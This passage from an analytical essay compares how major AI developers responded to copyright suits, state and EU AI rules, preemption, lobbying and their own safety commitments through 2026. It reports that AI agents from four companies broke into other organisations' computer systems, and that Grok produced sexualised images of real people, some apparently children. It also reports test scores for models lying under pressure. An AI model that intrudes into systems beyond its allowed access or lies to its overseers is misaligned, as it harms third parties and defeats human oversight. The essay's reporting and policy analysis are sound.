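Anthropic has not accepted that it owes authors anything for the training itself. When another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, the company's lawyer stressed Alsup's fair-use ruling, "which remains the law today". That overstates the ruling's force, because one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. A company with a general concern about harm might have paid for licences before anyone sued. Anthropic paid after a judge had ruled against it on piracy and a potentially ruinous trial was months away, so legal exposure explains its conduct better.

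Its rivals have defended themselves similarly. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Meta defeated a similar lawsuit, although the judge attributed the outcome to the plaintiffs' weak evidence and warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. OpenAI and Microsoft have been fighting a New York Times lawsuit over the use of its articles since 2023. OpenAI has also bought licences from publishers such as News Corp and the Associated Press, but maintains that training is fair use even without a licence. xAI joined the defendants in December 2025, when the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued it together with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the search company Perplexity.

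Anthropic was the first developer to settle a major American case of this kind, but it was also the first to face a damages trial on behalf of so many authors, so the settlement may not mean it is more accommodating than the others. Some authors and publishers rejected the settlement and are still suing. Music publishers want another $3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

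In late 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took on extra copyright risk to win customers. Each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its models produced. All four sell to companies whose lawyers ask about copyright risk, so competitive position explains the promises well. The promises also gave the four companies more reason to defend fair use, because losing would mean paying their customers' costs as well as their own.

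### California's training-data law

An author can't easily sue over a book without knowing that a developer used it. The California law AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contains copyrighted material. All six companies therefore had a reason to oppose it.

xAI was the one that sued. It filed its case days before the law took effect, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile posted summaries so general that they would tell an author very little. A company that can comply this cheaply has no need to go to court, so their compliance isn't evidence of much goodwill towards authors.

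The lawsuit over AB 2013 puts xAI at step 5, the highest on the scale of resistance. Fewer copyright owners had sued xAI than had sued OpenAI or Anthropic, so exposure alone doesn't explain why it fought hardest. One commercial reason is that xAI had caught up with the leading developers unusually fast and may have had more to lose by revealing how. Another possible explanation is Musk's willingness to sue. His companies had already sued advertisers, a media watchdog and a group that researches online hate, and he had personally sued OpenAI. This willingness isn't part of any of the three explanations, but it can matter more than they do in a company that one man controls.

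### The European code of practice

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code has three chapters:

- Under the transparency chapter, a company documents how it built a model and shares the information with regulators and with businesses that build on the model.
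- Under the copyright chapter, it keeps its web crawlers away from piracy sites, respects websites' instructions not to copy, handles complaints and tries to stop its models from reproducing protected work.
- The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires a safety framework.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, though Google objected that parts of it departed from EU copyright law and could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions "over-reach".

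Regulatory exposure doesn't explain this split. Google and Meta both had very high exposure, including a history of European fines, and they made opposite choices. High exposure is consistent with either choice, because a company that fears a regulator may sign to reassure it or refuse in order to avoid making new promises.

Differences in the companies' customers explain the split better. The four that signed everything sell AI or software to European businesses on a large scale, and those customers may hesitate to depend on a supplier in open dispute with the regulator. Meta and xAI have few such customers. The AI Act also limited what they gained by refusing, because it requires every developer of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

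xAI's choice of the safety chapter fits Musk's fear of catastrophe, and Meta, which showed the least sign of that fear, was the only one of the six to reject the chapter. Both companies also had practical reasons. xAI had already promised a framework in Seoul and was about to finish it, so the chapter added little to its obligations. Meta was still giving away model weights, which it could not control after release.

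### Colorado's discrimination law

Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so Colorado's 2024 discrimination act should have worried it most. But xAI again sued, although its chatbot has little to do with hiring. The Justice Department also sued, but Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices. EPIC said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

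xAI thus went to step 5 over a law that barely affected its business, having stayed silent on chatbot bills that threatened one of its products. This is close to the opposite of what regulatory exposure predicts. Politics is a more likely motive. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's act, claiming that it might force models to give false answers in order to avoid unequal results for different groups. Musk has made similar complaints about "woke" AI for years and presents Grok as the alternative. That reputation may also attract some customers, so competitive position could account for part of the decision.

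The lawsuits also cast some doubt on the idea that xAI stayed quiet about chatbots because trade associations were already speaking up. Trade associations also complained about Colorado's act, yet xAI still paid its own lawyers to challenge it.

### Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

xAI's largest present-harm scandal began in late December 2025. Users of X discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a bikini, and Grok often posted the result in public. Some of the people in the photographs were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

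Musk said people who used Grok to make illegal material would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which a spokesman for the British prime minister called insulting to victims. Five days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and California's attorney general had opened an investigation, the company announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. British and European regulators also investigated. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

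xAI could have added these safeguards before release, since they are not new or especially difficult and other developers' image tools already refused many such requests. It acted within about two weeks once several governments were threatening it, so regulatory exposure explains the repair well, but not why a company with so much to lose released the feature without the safeguards. The need to stand out from stronger rivals better explains that decision, since xAI had marketed Grok as less restricted than other chatbots.

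Meta and X had both supported the federal Take It Down Act in 2025, although their exposure suggested that they would resist rules on sexual deepfakes most. One reason may be that large networks already had the staff and software to remove images after a complaint. Opposing the act would also have been unpopular, as the First Lady campaigned for it and only two members of the House voted against it. Meta later sued a company that had used Meta's platforms to advertise an app for creating fake nude images.

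In April 2025, a month after xAI bought it, X sued Minnesota over a law against deepfakes meant to influence elections, arguing that the law violated free speech. X backed the other deepfake law, and the two laws differ more in how they fit Musk's idea of free speech than in their cost to X.

### Who wanted federal preemption

Federal preemption would let companies avoid fighting these laws state by state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the broadest version, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). House Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to that year's defence bill, a move Kleinman complained about in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*.

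Later proposals would have preempted fewer state laws. *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (WTOP News, 2026) describes the administration's March 2026 plan. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) covers the House bills that followed, and *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* (Business Today) covers a draft bill that Anthropic wrote.

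| Proposal | State rules it would have blocked | State rules it would have left alone |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years, including Colorado's discrimination act | General laws that treat AI like any other technology |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it told the Justice Department to challenge state laws and threatened the broadband funding of states with "onerous" ones | All of them, unless a court ruled otherwise |
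| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws the White House considered too burdensome, perhaps including parts of Texas's | Other parts of Texas's law, in one law professor's view |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years, including AB 2013 and parts of California's watermarking law | Laws on how people use AI, and general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws |
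| Federal Trade Commission proposal, July 2026 | Laws like Colorado's 2024 act, where they conflict with federal rules | Laws without such a conflict |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and general law |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | State and local rules on the same three subjects | Child protection, whistleblower and liability law |

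What a company's support for preemption reveals depends on when the company gave it. In 2025, a company that supported the moratorium was asking for relief from almost every AI-specific law on present harms that a state might pass. By late 2026, the proposals mostly concerned catastrophic risk, and a company could support one without trying to escape any rule on chatbots or discrimination. None of the proposals would have protected companies from copyright claims, because copyright is already federal law. The June 2026 draft would have preempted AB 2013, though, which could help authors find out whom to sue.

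OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for preemption in March 2025. OpenAI suggested relief from state laws for companies that voluntarily gave federal officials access to their models. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly urged the Senate to pass the moratorium. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, publicly warned against such bans at the time. He had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, so this is a small example of an executive's concern not determining his company's lobbying.

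Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that the company lobbied members of Congress to vote against the bill, which angered officials working on AI policy in the Trump administration. Defending the states' power to regulate it hurt Anthropic politically, so its position is better evidence of its motives than a statement supporting a bill with no chance of passing. However, state laws on present harms threatened Anthropic less than they threatened Google, Meta or OpenAI. Anthropic also cared about state laws on catastrophic risk, which the moratorium would have blocked too.

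xAI took no clear public position on the moratorium. Its lawsuits were aimed at a similar result, though, since a court that strikes down a state's law frees every developer from it.

The trade associations kept pushing for a single national standard. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue that CCIA expected from companies adopting AI faster. Nearly all of the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about growth, as with its estimate of what California's chatbot bill would cost.

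### Anthropic's own preemption proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) said Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a federal regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing, and even then only for specific functions such as testing models for catastrophic risks. States would keep their other powers. People could still bring claims under state law, and companies could not use compliance with federal rules as a defence.

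The last two conditions are the best evidence so far that Anthropic's concern about harm extends beyond catastrophe. Most companies that ask for a national standard want it to include protection from lawsuits, and Google had asked Hawaii to remove a right to sue. Anthropic turned down such protection while authors and music publishers were suing it, although those claims rest on federal law. The main cost of turning it down would come from future claims by adult users.

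Four months later, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The draft would override some of California's rules, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* contrasted it with the company's earlier statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Whether Anthropic had changed its position depends on whether its bill would be a strong federal law.

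Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's draft bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought it had stronger preemption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, and accused Anthropic's policy team of putting business interests and political risk ahead of safety. He also objected to the timing, because Republicans still controlled Congress and might pass preemption before leaving office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways. He also said a company might sensibly limit the government's emergency powers if it didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason not to, since the administration had barred it from Pentagon work in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

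Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, in a statement Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved their common law on liability. He added that Anthropic would revise the preemption section to give states a clearer role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators.

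The draft limits its preemption to rules on catastrophic risk, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to escape rules on present harms. It better supports the view that the company had grown warier of how the federal government might use its power over developers. Regulatory exposure explains that wariness well, because by October 2026 federal action had hurt Anthropic more than any of its rivals.

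### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2025, Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Microsoft has been spending roughly $10 million a year and Google somewhat more. These totals don't show which companies resist AI rules most, because they include lobbying on other subjects and companies don't have to report how much they spent on each. Meta's filings also cover privacy, children's use of social media, taxes and competition law. Microsoft also lobbies on cybersecurity and government contracts, Google faces two monopoly cases, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has rocket and satellite businesses.

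OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying totals are easier to interpret because both companies do little besides AI. OpenAI's total rose from about $1.8 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from about $0.7 million. But the totals don't show which side a company took, and Anthropic spent some of its money opposing a moratorium that other companies supported.

Campaign spending reveals more, because donors give to groups with stated aims. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began in 2025, supports candidates who want one national approach to AI. Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the network opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight, and it opposes federal preemption. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50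 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta set up two groups of its own for state elections.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million announced | The company's |
| Meta | Its California committee | $20 million announced | The company's |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million by October 2026 | The company's |
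| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | Their own |
| The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Leading the Future | $50 million | The firm's and the founders' own |

Alphabet and Microsoft also have political committees, which give to candidates of both parties. Federal law requires the money to come from employees and shareholders who choose to contribute, not from company funds. The donations serve all of a company's interests, not just those in AI.

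Reports differ on what the best-known total for Leading the Future, $125 million, represents. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes it as funding from donors. But Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) reported in February that it consisted of commitments to the group and associated organisations, which had about $70 million in cash at the start of the year.

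Meta's political spending closely matches its exposure to regulation, because state legislatures were passing most of the laws on chatbots and social media. The $65 million it announced for state politics is less than three hours of its 2025 revenue, so the company did not need to expect much in return.

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. The company said that the Brockmans had given their own money and were not acting on its behalf. That distinction matters legally, but a company's president is not an ordinary donor, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. Brockman later joined other executives in signing the voluntary safety accord that Trump arranged in September 2026, and by then OpenAI was calling for federal safety rules. The couple also backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports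 that Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, which suggests that colleagues or the public had made the donation uncomfortable for the company. His remark is weaker evidence that he had changed his mind about regulation.

Anthropic's donations went to the opposing side. A company that believed in its safety mission would fund a push for stricter laws, but so would a company trying to raise its rivals' costs. Anthropic was also in a dispute with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts bill on outside evaluations, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Its donations fit awkwardly with its own draft bill, since the group it funded opposed federal preemption while its lobbyists were circulating a draft that included a version of preemption. Anthropic could answer that it objects only to weak federal laws, but the draft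 might have confused candidates who took its allies' money and promised to protect state laws.

Much of the campaign money targeted rules on catastrophic risk rather than present harms. Think Big, which gets most of its money from Leading the Future, spent over $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's law on frontier models. He lost, and the amount spent gave other legislators a reason to avoid the subject. The group's ads were often designed to discuss the economy or immigration instead of AI, so it is hard to tell whether voters supported the donors' views on AI or had never heard of them.

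Leading the Future did less well in November. It had spent most of its money on candidates already expected to win, and most of its candidates in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED's reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own requirements. States could then keep stricter rules, so companies that had hoped for one national standard would still have to follow California's.

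## What companies did when commitments became costly or compulsory

Anthropic and Meta differ in founders, customers, products and ownership, and any of these could explain why their frameworks differ. Comparing the same company at different times avoids much of this problem. Anthropic had the same leaders in 2026 as in 2023, so if it loosened a promise, something other than its leadership had probably changed. By then, promises were becoming harder to keep as models approached the thresholds, and laws had begun to make some of them compulsory.

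### Old and new wording

The change was clearest at Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

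The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. The table leaves out Microsoft, which the institute did not rate.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: no training or deployment of catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards | February 2026: a promise to delay only in certain competitive conditions |
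| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models whose risk after safeguards is medium or lower | April 2025: release highly capable models once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with room to relax them if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
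| xAI | February 2025 draft: numerical thresholds for hacking ability | August 2025: no such thresholds |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk | By June 2026: new provisions on loss of control, but a weaker promise to pause, in the institute's judgment |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cited their rivals' conduct as a reason to relax their own commitments. Google argued that strong security does society less good if other developers leave equally capable models unprotected. OpenAI said it would relax its requirements in response to a rival only after confirming that the risks had changed. It would also announce the decision and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. xAI's best defence is that its February document was only a draft.

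This pattern was predictable from the companies' competitive positions, and two critics did predict it. In July 2024, before any of these revisions, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned, as Gallagher summarises in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that frontier training costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies that pay for it won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. On this view, even a company that starts out worried about safety must behave much like any other to stay at the frontier.

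### How long the promises lasted

If mission belief makes companies keep burdensome commitments, Anthropic's should have lasted longest. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment 29 months after publishing its first framework. OpenAI loosened its own commitment after 16 months, Google DeepMind after about nine and xAI after six. Meta's lasted at most 16 months. Leaving out Meta, whose date is uncertain, this order is what we would expect if mission belief had that effect.

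But the result depends on which of Anthropic's revisions we count. GovAI traces an escape clause through versions of the policy. In 2023, it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The figures of 16 months for OpenAI and nine for Google measure the time until each added a similar clause. By the same measure, Anthropic's promise lasted 13 months, and Anthropic was the first of the three to make this change.

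Even so, Anthropic kept the wording of an unconditional promise for longer than the others did. This had some value because, as GovAI points out, a public promise to pause makes it embarrassing to release a model without the promised safeguards. But GovAI also thinks that Anthropic was never very likely to pause, and that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The record therefore suggests that a company's beliefs had a small effect on how long it kept its promise, and that competition shaped the promises of all three early publishers.

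### Was Anthropic's promise unworkable?

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because parts of it no longer made sense. One difficulty was measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

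Another difficulty was security. RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", according to RAND. Reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a less flattering reason. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous delay. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. But there is a good safety argument for changing a promise that gives testers a reason to find nothing.

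Anthropic's central argument is that pausing alone could make the world more dangerous. This can be true, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a careful developer creates risk $r_c$ for each unit of AI activity, its rivals create $r_o$, and a fraction $f$ of the careful developer's activity moves to those rivals when it pauses. Pausing then raises the total risk only if

$$f\,r_o > r_c$$

If the careful developer is half as risky as its rivals, more than half its activity has to move to them before a pause increases total risk. If it is no safer than they are, a pause can't increase total risk. The calculation leaves out the safety research that Anthropic says it would lose by falling behind, and any time a pause would give governments to act. Even so, the argument depends heavily on Anthropic being much safer than its competitors, which Anthropic has an interest in believing.

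The new policy makes the dependence on rivals explicit. Its main promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
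| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and some competitors are careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

The last situation is the most dangerous and, given how short leads in AI tend to be, probably the most common.

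Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. PC Gamer quotes the first policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic could argue that the word "implicitly" limited what it had promised, but a reader in 2023 would still have taken the sentence as a promise, and Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years.

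The two GovAI researchers disliked the revision at first but came to accept much of it. They reasoned that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because using the clause would have encouraged Anthropic to understate the extra risk from its models. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

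This is a good defence of removing a promise that Anthropic didn't expect to keep, but it doesn't explain why the company replaced it with so little that was binding. GovAI suggests two commitments that would have been workable whatever rivals did. Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. A company that was only correcting an unworkable promise would have had no reason to avoid these commitments.

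Anthropic also changed its thresholds. Under the old policy, the next threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Reaching it would have obliged the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that even the higher threshold would not apply if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress stayed constant. It reasoned that such progress might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The clarification is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

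Some later revisions were stricter. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's beliefs explain these additions better than competition does, since no rival had anything like the trust.

In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed its change of policy on "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Competitive position is therefore the main explanation for the lost pause commitment. Belief explains some of what Anthropic kept, and the reply that its promises were unworkable is a serious one. That reply is much weaker for xAI, because a numerical test threshold is easy to apply. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds the month before xAI removed them.

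### Keeping the words and avoiding the cost

A company can also leave a promise in place and interpret it narrowly. Gallagher describes three such cases on behalf of the Midas Project, which campaigns for companies to keep their safety promises.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher,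 concluded that the wording was clear.

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. That same month, it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but a spokesperson said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When asked again, Google said it had done additional tests, and a week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This is plausible but unproven, because letting a model reason for longer can also raise its score.

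xAI committed the clearest breach. Its August 2025 framework set a limit for MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, and ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. It said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater risk with coding agents, because they act on computer systems instead of just answering questions. xAI also could have included an exception for coding models when it wrote the framework. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

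Competitive position fits all three cases, because each company released a product sooner than the stricter reading would have allowed. The differences in how the companies acted roughly match their ratings for belief. OpenAI disclosed the problem in its own report and Google claimed to have done extra tests, whereas xAI simply said that its rule did not apply.

### When frameworks became law

Frameworks became less voluntary in stages. From 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Developers could show compliance by following the safety chapter of the code of practice, which calls for a framework. The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine these developers a year later.

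California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher cites annual revenue of nearly $20 billion for Anthropic, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

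The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it along California's lines. The rewritten version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois lawmakers took up SB 315, a bill on the same subject.

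### From SB 1047 to the 2026 bills

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required far more than SB 53. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have sued a company that caused such harm or threatened public safety. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

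The table uses the scale of resistance from the chatbot bills, where 0 is support and 4 is open opposition.

| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Step 2: asked for major changes, then called the amended bill probably worthwhile | Step 0: endorsed it before the final vote |
| OpenAI | Step 4: opposed it in a public letter | Step 2: asked California to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead |
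| Google | Step 4: opposed it in its own name | Step 1: no clear public position, while trade associations opposed it |
| Meta | Step 4: opposed it in its own name | Step 1: praised it only after Newsom had signed it |
| Microsoft | Step 1: no clear public position | Step 1: no clear public position |
| xAI | Step 0: Musk said California should probably pass it | Step 1: no clear public position |

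SB 1047 is the strongest evidence in Musk's favor. The regulatory exposure explanation predicts that all six companies would resist the bill, because it would have covered nearly all of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta did resist it, but Musk supported it even though xAI was about to train models large enough to be covered. His support fits the defense that he wanted rules for everyone and saw no point in restricting himself first. It also fits the interests of a newcomer whose larger rivals would have had to slow down too. Still, no other leader offered as much support without first asking for changes.

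Anthropic was more guarded. It asked legislators to drop most of the enforcement that would apply before a catastrophe, and to hold a company responsible afterwards if its poor safety plan had contributed. After they accepted many of its suggestions, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he wasn't certain. A company determined to bind its rivals, whether from belief or to raise their costs, would have pushed harder for the bill. OpenAI's opposition was more surprising, since Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models. When the bill was close to passing, OpenAI argued that only Congress should regulate them.

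Companies resisted regulation less by 2025, but it also demanded less of them. SB 53 did not require audits or a shutdown capability, created no new liability for catastrophes, and mostly required companies to publish and follow documents they had already written. The companies divided again in 2026 over bills that would give independent evaluators a role. Anthropic supported California's new law on such evaluators and disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a similar proposal in Massachusetts. We would expect this division if the companies were acting on their beliefs about safety, but also if Anthropic wanted to raise its rivals' costs, because it had already promised to let evaluators in.

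### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the state to enforce instead of offering its own strict policy. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The state therefore could not use SB 53 to enforce the detailed promises in Anthropic's own policy. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document.

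Anthropic says it uses separate documents so that its main policy can concentrate on the risks it considers most serious. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by thresholds that differ from the company's own, and with separate documents Anthropic doesn't have to rewrite its main policy whenever a legislature chooses a new definition. But it could have kept the documents separate and still included its stronger promises in the compliance document.

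This is one of the few cases in which belief and regulatory exposure predict different conduct from Anthropic. In 2023, its founders wanted commitments that outsiders could check, and a law that penalises a company for breaking its own framework was a chance to make those commitments firmer. Anthropic instead did what a cautious lawyer would advise, as regulatory exposure predicts.

Exposure explains less well why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment two months later. The timing fits the prediction that companies will abandon voluntary extras once a framework law is in force. But the separate document already shielded the pause commitment from SB 53, so Anthropic didn't need to drop the commitment to avoid a penalty under that law. Anthropic could still have faced claims that it deceived customers or investors, and it was moving toward a stock market listing. OpenAI, Google and xAI had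 loosened their frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law can't have been the main cause of their revisions.

The new voluntary policy also went beyond the law in places, for example by including a published roadmap of safety goals. Its risk reports add less to what the law requires because, according to GovAI, they contain broadly the same information that companies are asked to give regulators under California law and the European code.

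A framework law can thus discourage the most specific promises while requiring every company to publish some. Gallagher proposes copying financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards, companies follow them and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, sees an advantage in SB 53's lack of detail because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best standards.

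### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, four of the six companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The table draws on the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Company | Date of disclosure | What happened | How it came out, or the company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and an unknown security flaw | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
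| Anthropic | 30 July | Claude broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | A Muse model broke into another company | Meta blamed a misconfigured test by the security company Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini had broken into three companies in May | The Wall Street Journal asked about it |

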